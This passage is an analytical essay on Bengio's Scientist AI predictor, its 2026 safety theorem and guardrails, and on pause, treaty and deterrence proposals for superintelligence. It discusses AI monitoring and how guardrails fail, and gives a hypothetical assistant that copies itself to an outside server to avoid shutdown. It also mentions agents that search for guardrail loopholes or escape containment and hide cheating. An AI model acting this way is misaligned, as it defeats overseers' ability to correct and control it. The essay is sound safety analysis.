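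One reader replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing caused another. The author answered that the first assumption wouldn't help much, and that a system relying on the second would be an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

The author is right that someone has to act, but under the plan, people can do it. The Scientist AI is supposed to propose experiments according to how much they would reduce its uncertainty. If it thinks the two theories about the drug are equally likely, more records would not help it choose between them. A trial that assigned the drug by coin toss could give it up to one bit of information, enough to settle the question. Doctors would run the trial, and the results would be added to the data. This would be slower, as Gwern had argued.

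The part that proposes experiments is the most agent-like in the design, because its training favors proposals for their expected results. Bengio and colleagues would train it on outcomes simulated by the world model instead of real ones, and would exclude experiments that tamper with the source of the information. This puts it far below the stock-price system on MacDermott's spectrum, but not at the bottom.

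### A forecast that changes the vote

The defender who said an oracle's answers don't depend on how people respond made an exception for predictions that make themselves true. Suppose candidate A will get 51 percent of the vote if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a forecast that A will win could raise that share in a town where voters like to back the favorite, or lower it in a town where the favorite's supporters become complacent and stay home.

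| Published forecast | A's share where voters back the favorite | A's share where the favorite's supporters stay home |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 51% |
| A will win | 54% | 48% |
| A will lose | 47% | 53% |

In the first town, either forecast comes true. Both would be equally accurate, so if a system is trained only for accuracy, whatever quirk decides its forecast also decides the election. If that quirk favored the same party every time, the system would behave as though it wanted that party in power, without ever making a false prediction. This is one way a system with no hidden aims could end up with the lasting goal that the first Alignment Forum commenter described. In the second town, neither forecast can come true.

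Bengio and colleagues would ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. It would then forecast 51 percent in both towns, and it would no longer have a choice between two correct answers. But publishing the forecast would make it wrong. A would get 54 percent in the first town and 48 percent in the second, where A would lose an election that the system had forecast A would win.

The LessWrong reader who went through the paper made this objection in general terms. People want predictions so that they can act on them, but such a system can only predict a world in which they don't. The reader added that a world without the system would differ in other ways, because its chips and electricity would be used for something else and the scientists who built it would be doing other work. This second problem arises only if people ask the system to assume that it doesn't exist. They could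 instead ask it to assume that someone will delete its answer unread, which wouldn't change what the chips, electricity and scientists were used for or working on.

Deletion is also the safer assumption mathematically. The probability of Y given X is

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

If X is impossible, this ratio is zero divided by zero, and training can't favor any answer over another. Once the data is full of news stories about the Scientist AI, the assumption that it doesn't exist nearly contradicts the data. Bengio and colleagues would have the system reject questions whose assumptions are too improbable. They also suggest using a second copy to judge whether showing people the first copy's answer would do harm. In the towns, the second copy could warn that publishing the forecast would change the vote, and officials could keep the forecast private.

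How much usefulness a system loses under this approach depends on what people use it for. A guardrail loses little. Its owners can ask what would happen if an agent deleted a folder and nobody read the guardrail's answer. This tells them nearly everything they want to know, because the answer can affect the outcome only by letting the deletion go ahead, which the question already assumes. An adviser on economic policy loses far more, because it can describe only an economy in which nobody took its advice.

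The question about an unread answer also doesn't remove every effect of the answers that people do read. As the LessWrong reader noted, the system's answers can change the world, and those changes can later appear in its data. If developers retrain it after each election, it will learn from results that its own published forecasts helped to produce, even though it keeps no record of those forecasts. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues tried to address this kind of feedback in a formal proof.

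## The 2026 safety case for a disinterested predictor

LawZero announced the proof on 2 July 2026 in a press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. In the paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues call a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in the consequences of its predictions. They argue that developers who label their data and train their system in a particular way would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio was already hopeful about this work in January, when he told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin."

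Longtime safety researchers had discussed Bengio's earlier proposals at length on the forums. A limited search found no replies from them to this paper, only press coverage such as Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). The unattributed criticisms below are therefore not theirs, though several apply objections they raised against earlier versions of the plan.

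### "Someone said X" and "X is true"

Before training, developers would label direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems as facts. They would label everything else as a "communication act," which records only who said what and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 meters per second squared. The data would record that the society stated this in 2025, but would leave open whether it is true.

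The system then has to explain why the record exists. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for it, and these must include the claim itself. The predictor therefore has to give a probability to "the Earth is flat" whenever its data includes someone saying so. That probability can be very low if another explanation fits the rest of the data better, for instance that the speaker belongs to a group with a shared false belief.

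Suppose a thousand people say that the Earth is flat, and each statement is 1.1 times as likely if the Earth is flat as if it isn't. A system that treated them as independent witnesses would multiply the odds of a flat Earth by 1.1^1000, or about 10^41. If it instead explained the statements by a group whose members repeat one another, it would count them as roughly one witness and multiply the odds by 1.1.

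Bengio discussed the scheme in April with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Wiblin pointed out that today's language models don't say the Earth is flat either. Bengio agreed that they don't, unless they are playing someone who believes it. He said he was more concerned about biases that most people share, which he thinks models do repeat. Those are harder to correct because the data may contain little that contradicts them.

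The verified facts would come mostly from mathematics, computer code and science. Bengio said their main purpose is to teach the system the form "X is true," so that people can later use the same form to ask about psychology or politics, where almost nothing is verified. Wiblin could imagine this working well or "completely falling apart." Bengio expected that if it failed, the system would give probabilities far from 0 and 1, indicating uncertainty.

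The predictor could also be confidently wrong, because it might learn that outside mathematics, "X is true" means roughly "well-informed people would say X." Bengio and colleagues think it will learn real causes instead, because they explain more with fewer assumptions. If a compound is poisonous, that one fact accounts for laboratory reports, warning labels and news stories in many languages. But they present this as an assumption that developers need to test.

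### Training that ignores consequences

The other half of the design is consequence invariance, the rule that training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause in the world. Developers may score it only on how well it accounts for a fixed set of data. They can teach it to predict what would happen if they published an answer, but they can't reward it because the result was good or select the version whose forecasts came true after release.

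In the interview, Bengio said that earlier researchers had assumed an oracle would learn by being rewarded for good predictions in the future. Such an oracle might lie to get more computing power, or kill everyone because an empty world is easier to predict. This concern explains why he wants to train on the past. His account of the earlier research is unfair to Armstrong and O'Rorke, who had proposed scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody read.

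The paper also gives a formal version. Let σ be a way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, such as exchanging heads and tails for coins that nobody has tossed yet. For any predictor Q, σQ is the predictor that gives the same answers with the futures swapped. Training is consequence-invariant if

ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1})

where ν is the probability that one step of training turns the predictor on the right of the bar into the one on the left. If developers secretly rewarded predictors for producing heads, training would favor those predictors over their mirror images, and the two sides would differ.

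Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. The published forecast sets the odds of each move, within limits, so a predictor could steer the counter toward a number by forecasting moves in that direction. A predictor whose answers respect the left-right symmetry can't steer the counter to 5 from every starting point, because if it pushes right at 3, it must push left equally hard at −3. But it can steer the counter to 0, which is its own mirror image.

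They acknowledge this gap and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they don't analyze. Two political parties with different policies aren't mirror images, so the formal condition may do little to prevent bias toward one of them.

When the town retrains its forecaster after every election, the results become ordinary records in the next training run, and the rule ensures that the predictor gains nothing from having influenced them. But the theorem covers only a single run. If a company keeps the designs whose published forecasts came true and abandons the rest, it is selecting designs by the consequences of their forecasts over several years, much as Hendrycks feared.

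### The theorem

The theorem concerns a predictor whose answers must pass a guardrail. Designers describe a harm in ordinary language. Before releasing any answer, a surrounding program called the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of that harm. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would, and a 30 percent chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

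A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, using it would raise the odds of the harm by more than a limit set by the designers. The theorem says that at any step *t* of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous at step *t*) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The two factors come from sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by training score, which measures how far a predictor is from the honest posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when developers choose a network's settings at random. C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

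The proof takes a few lines. Within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad times the share at the start, which is at most R_shell. The average over the bands can't exceed the largest possible share.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra if C_bad is bounded. It also applies to reinforcement learning, although C_bad might then be enormous. Honest labels and consequence invariance are reasons to expect both factors to be small, but the algebra doesn't depend on them. Nobody can calculate either factor directly.

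Bengio told Wiblin that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialized network couldn't do, and asked, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" Very little can, because nearly all such networks know nothing. But R_shell also covers the bands with excellent scores, where a random network would be extremely capable. R_shell therefore measures the danger of drawing settings at random until a set works, a method that a commenter on the 2025 plan had said nobody would consider safer. The paper acknowledges that its case depends on dangerous predictors being rare at every score, and argues for this separately.

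### Ten thousand errors that fit together

According to that argument, serious harm requires coordinated dishonesty. Suppose the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 users who were healthy when they started. Bengio and colleagues imagine that this takes 100 bad replies to each person, so the guardrail must wrongly approve 10,000 replies. If one predictor in a hundred makes each error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make them all is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

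They call this number illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the number depends heavily on it. A network that approves one manipulative reply to a lonely user will probably approve the next one for the same reason. If one predictor in a million has a blind spot that covers all such replies, the share is at least one in a million, no matter how many replies the harm takes.

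An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. A predictor can differ from the honest one in about as many dimensions as there are questions, and only some of those dimensions matter for a given harm. If 10,000 out of a million matter and errors point in random directions, then on average 1 percent of an error (by squared length) falls in the dimensions that matter, and the chance that at least 2 percent does is below 10^−849. But real networks don't err in random directions, and according to the appendix, the estimate can fail badly if harmful errors lie where the training score barely penalizes them.

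Training could also make a rare fault common without rewarding it directly, as in the research on "trait hitchhiking." With the earlier example's 1.2-fold advantage per round, a habit that began in one attempt in a billion would reach half of all attempts after about 114 rounds. The predictor's training rewards accuracy instead of success in the world, which removes the most obvious source of such an advantage. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether some dangerous habit happens to accompany accuracy.

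### What the theorem leaves out

Bengio and colleagues exclude several risks from their safety case: misuse by people, the predictor's honest mistakes when it has too little data or computing power, agents built on top of it, questions designed to trick it, and groups of predictors that interact. A single honest mistake could cause a disaster, for example if a laboratory asks whether a new virus is harmless and gets the wrong answer.

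The theorem also measures danger by the harm expected under the honest posterior, so it doesn't count hazards for which the data contains no evidence. Designers must separately establish that the guardrail would be adequate even with a perfect predictor. If the guardrail allows any answer that raises the odds of harm by less than 5 percent, a hundred such answers could together multiply the odds by about 130.

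The exclusion of tricks matters most for the predictor's first intended job, checking agents built by other companies. If an agent searches for loopholes, as it might with the 2024 guardrail, it supplies the coordination that would otherwise require a hidden goal in the predictor. Bengio told Wiblin that a completely adversarial case is "hopeless" because no guardrail is perfect. He was describing an agent that has learned how the guardrail responds, but a company could produce such an agent unintentionally by training it with the guardrail switched on.

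### Experiments that nobody has reported yet

The paper reports no experimental results. It proposes asking the predictor about the same claim in both forms, and checking that its answers stay the same when the wording is paraphrased or translated and don't contradict each other. To test R_shell, researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Researchers could also check whether anything that guides training, such as the size of the network's updates, predicts which networks are dangerous. If it does, C_bad may be large.

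Bengio described two more experiments to Wiblin. LawZero could train models with fewer than 10 billion adjustable weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It could also retrain a larger existing model in the new way and measure whether deception falls as retraining continues. The mathematical guarantee would not apply to the retrained model, though Bengio thinks that model would probably be fine. His team has already had trouble measuring whether such retraining reduces ability. Most of the open models it tried score lower on standard tests after a little retraining on anything, perhaps because their makers had trained them too closely to the tests.

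In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* still described the honest AI as something researchers were building.

### What happens to the older objections

The paper narrows the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the vault example, "the camera showed a diamond" is a measurement, "the guard said the diamond was safe" is a communication act, and "the diamond is in the vault" is a hypothesis about the world. The owner can ask about the hypothesis directly because it is expressed in English. In an ordinary network, nobody knows where to look for that belief or what form it takes.

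The owner still has to trust that the sentence means the same thing to the predictor when a thief does something unlike anything in the data. Bengio and colleagues expect the meaning to hold because the same words have to make sense in a huge number of other contexts. They concede that the predictor may also contain knowledge it can't express in words, and that they haven't solved this part of the problem. They argue that hidden knowledge could do serious harm only through many coordinated wrong answers, but this argument is only as strong as the estimates of R_shell and C_bad.

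They have a better answer to the problem of forecasts that change what they predict. Instead of asking about an unread answer, as in the 2025 plan, the scaffold asks what would happen if it published a particular probability *q*, and looks for one that remains correct after publication:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

The "do" means that the scaffold sets the published value itself, so the predictor doesn't treat it as evidence about the past. In the town where voters back the favorite, a forecast that A will win and a forecast that A will lose both pass this test, so the scaffold must choose between them by written rules that people can inspect. In the town where the favorite's supporters stay home, neither forecast passes, so the scaffold looks for a less definite one or publishes the one that comes closest to passing.

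This prevents a hidden quirk of the predictor from determining the election result, as long as the scaffold follows its rules. But the rules, which someone has to write, may now determine the result. The paper suggests preferring the answer with the lower predicted harm, but this will not help much in choosing between two ordinary candidates.

The paper makes progress on whether a predictor could become an agent by itself, but doesn't settle the question. The predictor gets no direct reward for outcomes, which puts it at the safe end of MacDermott's spectrum. It could still become an agent by accident, and the theorem's bound on the chance of that depends on two numbers that nobody knows. The paper doesn't try to stop people from turning the predictor into an agent, which Bengio now plans to do himself.

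### Turning the predictor into an agent

Wiblin reminded Bengio of the old criticism that anyone could turn an oracle into an agent by asking it which action would achieve a goal. Bengio said he would do essentially that, but would also ask it about safety. He admitted that his earlier talks had overemphasized that the system was not an agent, even though companies want agents.

Putting the questions to the predictor produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. In the example of the translation assistant whose computer will shut down before its report is finished, a program asks the predictor for two probabilities for each possible action.

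| Possible action | Chance of finishing the report | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Let the computer go off | 20% | 0.01% |
| Ask the manager to leave it on | 85% | 0.02% |
| Copy itself to an outside server | 98% | 5% |

A policy that only maximizes the chance of finishing the task will copy the assistant to the server. The predictor has no goal of keeping the assistant on, but its honest answers show that staying on helps, and the instrumental goal returns when the policy acts on those answers. If the policy first rejects every action with more than a 1 percent chance of harm, it will ask the manager instead.

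The agent is therefore only as safe as its estimates of harm, and the policy might search for errors in them. Bengio told Wiblin that, to address this, the system would estimate how reliable each of its probabilities was and reject an action if it was too unsure. He said developers would train the policy and the guardrail together as one network, so that the policy never learned to exploit places where the guardrail was uncertain. He also said the same kind of mathematics would give this agent an exponentially small chance of achieving a difficult, harmful goal.

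The July paper doesn't contain that proof, and it leaves the design of agents to later work. It also warns that training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure toward agency the design is meant to exclude. Bengio would avoid this by training on records of any agent's actions and their results, which he thinks could also teach practical skills such as using a web page. But training that favors actions for reaching a goal contains a signal about consequences, even if the data is old. The argument for a small C_bad relied on the absence of such a signal, so the agent's safety case will need a new argument.

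### Wiblin's doubts

Wiblin estimated that using a Scientist AI as a monitor would double a company's computing bill, because the company would have to train two equally capable models. Bengio said this was roughly right, though a guardrail might need less computing power because it specializes in predicting harm. A full agent would need as much computing power as the leading models, which would cost billions of dollars. LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors by then and was negotiating with governments. Canada and Germany have jointly committed up to $300 million to LawZero, according to PR Newswire's Chinese-language press release *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*.

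He also asked what LawZero could do in the time available. Bengio plans to start with a rough guardrail that may not meet the theorem's conditions, and to strengthen it if there is time. The agent with the full guarantee might take "more years than months." The interview summary in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026) reports that unnamed critics doubt the method would be technically solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

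Many safety researchers would rather improve the methods companies already use. Wiblin illustrated their reasoning with an example. If fixing the worst practices cuts the chance of disaster from 50 percent to 10, that is worth four times as much as cutting it from 10 percent to zero. Bengio answered that people should do both, since his research would cost a fraction of what companies spend. This is a good answer if money is the main constraint, but a weaker one if the two approaches compete for the same few researchers.

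Bengio expects a Scientist AI to reason better than current models because it has to build its conclusions from statements it can check against one another. Wiblin was skeptical, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if that were true. Bengio replied that companies didn't understand the method yet because he hadn't published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to what they already had. Wiblin suggested that a company behind its competitors might have more reason to risk trying a new method, and Bengio found this plausible.

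The mathematics has been public since July, which removes one reason for companies to ignore it, but they still lack an experiment showing that the method works. In October Bengio published an open letter in the newsletter Transformer, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), addressed to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He had told Wiblin in April that he would rather see a coalition of governments fund the most advanced systems.

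## Whether pauses, treaties and regulation suffice

Even if Bengio's predictor worked, it would not stop a company or government from building a dangerous system of another kind, so the two groups have also argued about how to prevent that. Their disagreement became public in late March 2023, when Bengio and Russell signed a letter asking for a six-month pause and Yudkowsky refused to sign it.

### Six months or indefinitely

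In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the laboratories were racing to build systems that even their makers couldn't understand or reliably control. It wanted the laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to agree on safety rules that would make any system following them safe beyond a reasonable doubt. If the laboratories didn't stop voluntarily, it wanted governments to make them. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research and sales of existing products could continue.

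In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected the people who had signed the letter calling for one. He refrained from signing because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as training became more efficient, and track every specialized chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips anyway, he thought the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

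He thought a short pause couldn't work because people would get only one critical try at alignment and because alignment would take too long. Getting from the first ideas about AI to GPT-4 had taken more than 60 years, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. If he is right, a six-month pause provides about one-sixtieth of the time needed. He also wrote in TIME that if people held AI to the engineering standards of an ordinary bridge, the whole field would have to close the next day.

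Yudkowsky was right, by the letter's standard, that a six-month pause was too short. The letter's organizers could answer that they wanted time to write rules and never expected anyone to solve alignment by September. But the rules were supposed to make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and nobody in 2023 knew how to show that a system much more capable than GPT-4 met that standard.

The letter drew attention and more than 30,000 signatures, but no company paused. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organized it, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected one to. He blamed a "race to the bottom" in which executives who might have liked to stop couldn't do so alone.

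### Licenses, liability and defensive laboratories

The newly concerned scientists then asked for regulation. In their 2023 paper on managing extreme risks, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and their co-authors wanted governments to be ready to license the development of the most capable systems, to test them for dangerous abilities, and to halt work on any that were too dangerous. They also wanted developers to be legally liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented.

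Liability works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion is considering a project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $500 million. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Liability could still make companies more careful about smaller accidents, some of which have the same causes as the largest harms.

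The longtime researchers objected to licensing mainly because it assumes somebody knows what a safe system looks like. An aviation regulator can refuse to certify an airplane because engineers have spent a century learning why airplanes crash. In Soares's hypothetical, the officials who had to choose between AI companies after a halt had no such knowledge.

How serious this is depends on who bears the burden of proof. If officials must show that a system is dangerous before they can stop it, their ignorance helps the developer. If the developer must show that the system is safe, as Bengio and his co-authors proposed, and nobody knows how to do that, officials should refuse every application. Licensing would then amount to the halt Yudkowsky wants, at least in countries that adopted it. Soares's objection is therefore mainly about whether officials would keep refusing for years while companies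 showed them plausible test results and warned that China was catching up.

Bengio thought rules might fail. His essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), in the Journal of Democracy, proposed a network of publicly supervised, nonprofit laboratories that would develop defenses against rogue AIs, including defensive AIs. The laboratories would be in several countries and independent of companies and of any one government. If one lost control of its AI, or a government took one over, the others could respond. They would keep some of their methods secret so that an attacker couldn't study them.

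Bengio had conceded in his FAQ that year that this kind of defense needs aligned AI, so the laboratories would have to solve alignment before the attackers arrived. His later work on Scientist AI is partly an attempt to design the AI such laboratories would run. Meanwhile, they could do useful work that doesn't require a superhuman defender, such as finding security flaws in power grids before an attacker does.

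Some veterans welcomed partial measures as steps toward stronger ones. In October 2023 Christiano wrote about responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to stop if its models become dangerous in specified ways before it has adequate protections. He thought a lasting, enforced global pause that also covered hardware would reduce risk more, but that it would be costly and politically difficult, and he didn't want it to be the only option. He argued that good scaling policies could provide most of the benefit, appeal to people who weren't convinced of the danger, and make effective regulation more likely.

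### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks focused more on rivalry between states. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper argued that no great power would let another gain permanent dominance through AI. If one state tried, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that ruined training runs, and could go as far as bombing data centers. Knowing this, each state would hold back. The paper called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and said it already roughly described relations between the United States and China.

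To make it more stable, they suggested that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and that they build data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill few people. They also wanted states to keep chips and the most capable models away from terrorists, and to make more of their own chips so that a war over Taiwan wouldn't cut off their supply.

David Abecassis of MIRI's technical governance team replied the next month by comparing the plan with what deterrence normally requires. A state has to know which actions its rivals won't tolerate. Its rivals have to be able to detect those actions in time to respond, and the state has to believe that they can and will respond. He concluded that the plan didn't yet meet these conditions and needed clearer red lines, drawn earlier in development.

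His most important point is about timing. A missile launch is visible, but a training run that produces a superintelligence may look much like one that produces a better chatbot. Hendrycks and his co-authors were particularly worried about AIs that do AI research to produce still better AIs. Rivals who wait for clear evidence of this may have only weeks to act, or may already be too late, but if they don't wait, they will sometimes attack an ordinary commercial project.

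The stakes also make deterrence harder than it was with nuclear weapons. A government that starts a nuclear war expects to lose nearly everything, but one whose data centers are sabotaged can repair them and try again. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and would lose 10 if saboteurs wrecked its data centers. A bid for dominance is then worth making unless its rivals have at least a 91 percent chance of stopping it in time, since 0.09 × 100 is about equal to 0.91 × 10.

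Under deterrence, each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. A treaty would define the limit in advance and provide inspectors to check compliance, which would meet several of the conditions Abecassis listed. He wasn't objecting to force as such, since Yudkowsky's proposal and MIRI's later draft treaty also depend on it.

### A statement, a draft treaty and a coalition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a second appeal, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed. Russell described it as only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. But the wording is much closer to Yudkowsky's 2023 article than to the six-month letter, because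 the prohibition has no end date.

The following month, MIRI published a detailed plan for such a prohibition, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming dangerously more capable but let people keep using existing systems. MIRI's short *Summary* (2026) presents the plan as one example of the agreement many people have called for. The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book also has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose writers note that they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law.

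The draft would prohibit training any system with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 took. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in registered facilities that inspectors could monitor. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40 percent of that. At that rate, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit, so somebody with a small unregistered cluster couldn't easily exceed it.

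That calculation holds only while training methods stay the same. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, after three years the same 16 chips could produce in about ten weeks what once took five years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient or violations harder to detect. This is the most intrusive part of the draft, because enforcing it would require finding out what researchers were thinking about and discussing, not just counting chips. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, had acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

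Bengio proposed a different kind of agreement in the April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He told Wiblin that a coalition of governments should develop advanced AI together. In his view, companies and countries cut corners on safety because each would fall behind if it didn't, and a joint project would remove that pressure. Members would commit to building AI safely, sharing its benefits and never using it to dominate other countries. Democracies would start the coalition, which would eventually include everyone.

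| | October 2025 statement | MIRI's draft | Bengio's coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members may not do | Develop superintelligence (no technical definition) | Train above 10^24 operations, or do certain research | Develop AI unsafely, or use it to dominate others |
| Who starts | Not stated | The United States and China | A group of democracies |
| How members check on each other | Not stated | Chip tracking, inspections, intelligence | Verification methods that still need research |
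| What happens to violators | Not stated | Pressure that can end in the use of force | Little detail so far |
| When it ends | When there is scientific consensus and public support | When development no longer carries these risks | No end, because members keep building |

Vagueness helped the statement attract signatures, much as it had helped the one-sentence statement of 2023. But a government couldn't enforce it as written, because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence. MIRI's limit on computing power is crude and would forbid many harmless systems, but inspectors can check compliance.

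The two groups would also disagree about the condition for ending the prohibition. Bengio and Hinton would presumably trust a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence was safe. Yudkowsky thinks most AI scientists don't understand the problem, so their consensus wouldn't reassure him much.

A related complaint on LessWrong was that MIRI's draft treaty has no plan for ending the halt. One worry was that the world might pause for 30 years and then move very quickly from weak AI to superintelligence, when a gradual approach would be safer. A reader who supported the treaty answered that anyone able to hold AI back for 30 years could also choose to proceed slowly afterward. That seems right if the same institutions are still in control by then, which nobody can guarantee.

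### Why the two plans begin with different countries

Bengio co-wrote a more detailed plan for middle-sized countries, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, with Adrien Abecassis (not MIRI's David Abecassis), Barry and colleagues (2025). They argue that such countries could build leading AI models together and need to do so to protect their sovereignty, economies and democratic values. The *Blueprint* estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent.

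Computing power accounts for much of the difference between the two plans. The United States and China together have about 90 percent of it, so a treaty to stop AI development has to include both. Bengio's coalition could start without either, but even if every other country joined, it would have only about a tenth of the total. It couldn't stop the American companies, and would struggle to keep up with them by the usual methods.

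Bengio hopes it could overtake them with a better method, such as Scientist AI, which might be safer and more capable. Members would then have something to bargain with. He quoted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who had told the World Economic Forum that a country is either at the table or on the menu. Hemmadi (2025) reported that Bengio had given Canada similar advice the previous autumn, warning that the alternative was domination by the United States, China and their technology companies.

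MIRI would probably see a coalition building Bengio's Scientist AI as one more competitor in the race. The coalition might show the others a safer way to proceed if Scientist AI works as Bengio hopes. Otherwise, it will have added another project that could lose control of its AI and given the companies a reason to hurry.

Forum readers who discussed the interview suggested combining the two ideas. One thought Scientist AI would be more promising if a global ban on superintelligence came first and developers then adopted it as the careful way forward. Without a ban, this reader expected most people to ignore its warnings. In the reader's example, Scientist AI gives a plan for aligning a superintelligence an 88.5 percent chance of failing. A few sensible people would give up on the plan, but many others would never ask about the risk, or would ask only how to build a superintelligence. Still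 others would go ahead anyway, to get there before more reckless developers. The reader guessed that Bengio would agree, and he probably would, since he also says technical safety isn't enough without international agreements.

### Who would control the AI

By April 2026 Bengio thought people were more likely to use AI to seize power than to lose control of AI by accident. In an interview summarized by 80000_Hours, he described a small group that could use AI to watch everyone, shape public opinion, find and kill its opponents, and build weapons that no other country could resist. Past dictatorships eventually fell, but he thought one with these tools would be much harder to remove. A perfectly aligned AI wouldn't prevent this, because it would do what the dictators wanted.

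He said he changed his ranking because he now saw a way to avoid unintended loss of control. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because a safe method makes accidents less likely only if developers use it, and at the time LawZero hadn't built the system or persuaded a leading company to adopt it. If his method fails or arrives too late, accidental loss of control will be about as likely as it was before he thought of it.

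Bengio hasn't dropped the older concern about loss of control. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, December 2025) lists it as a danger, along with concentrated power and the chaos that weak groups could cause with powerful AI. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered in September 2026, opens with AI agents that had escaped containment, launched cyberattacks and hidden their cheating.

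How governments should organize AI development depends on which danger is greater. If it is accidents, it makes sense to have as few advanced projects as possible and to watch them closely. But if it is a seizure of power, a single project would give a would-be dictator the means to carry it out. Bengio therefore wants perhaps ten governments to share control, so that one bad member can't take over.

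Wiblin wasn't sure that a project run jointly by governments was safer than leaving AI to a company, which at least doesn't have an army. He said that ten or twenty governments could join together to oppress the rest of the world, that one of them might later seize control of the project, and that some leaders might use the AI against their own citizens. Bengio answered that the members should all start as democracies and sign a clear commitment to the public good, but he admitted that he couldn't guarantee the result.

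Suppose each of ten member governments has an independent 5 percent chance of turning authoritarian over some period. The chance that six or more do, enough to control a majority vote, is about 3 in a million, though this is too low because countries tend to turn authoritarian together. The chance that at least one government does is 40 percent. Sharing control is therefore excellent protection against misuse that requires a majority, but it does little if any member can copy the model and run it independently. The security of the data centers may matter as much as the voting rules.

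The problem is less severe under a halt, because there would be no superintelligence to seize. But MIRI's plan would gather the world's AI chips in a limited number of places under international supervision. Whoever controlled the supervisors could restart development ahead of everyone else, so the treaty would need safeguards against the people enforcing it.

### The argument over law in 2026

In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Yudkowsky (2026) explained in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* why he opposed such attacks but still wanted governments to use force. He distinguished unpredictable violence from lawful force that people can foresee and avoid. He also argued that attacks on individuals are useless because other researchers and companies would take over the work. Nvidia sells every chip it makes, so if one customer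 were ruined, another would buy its share of the chips.

His argument applies to partial regulation too. Closing one coal plant slightly reduces warming, but he wrote that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would delay everyone's death slightly rather than reduce the number of deaths by 5 percent. Even if Iceland were the only place that allowed data centers, in his view, one there could still produce the AI that kills everybody. When people drafting a national ban on new data centers asked his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from another country. They later added a rule against exporting chips to countries without similar laws.

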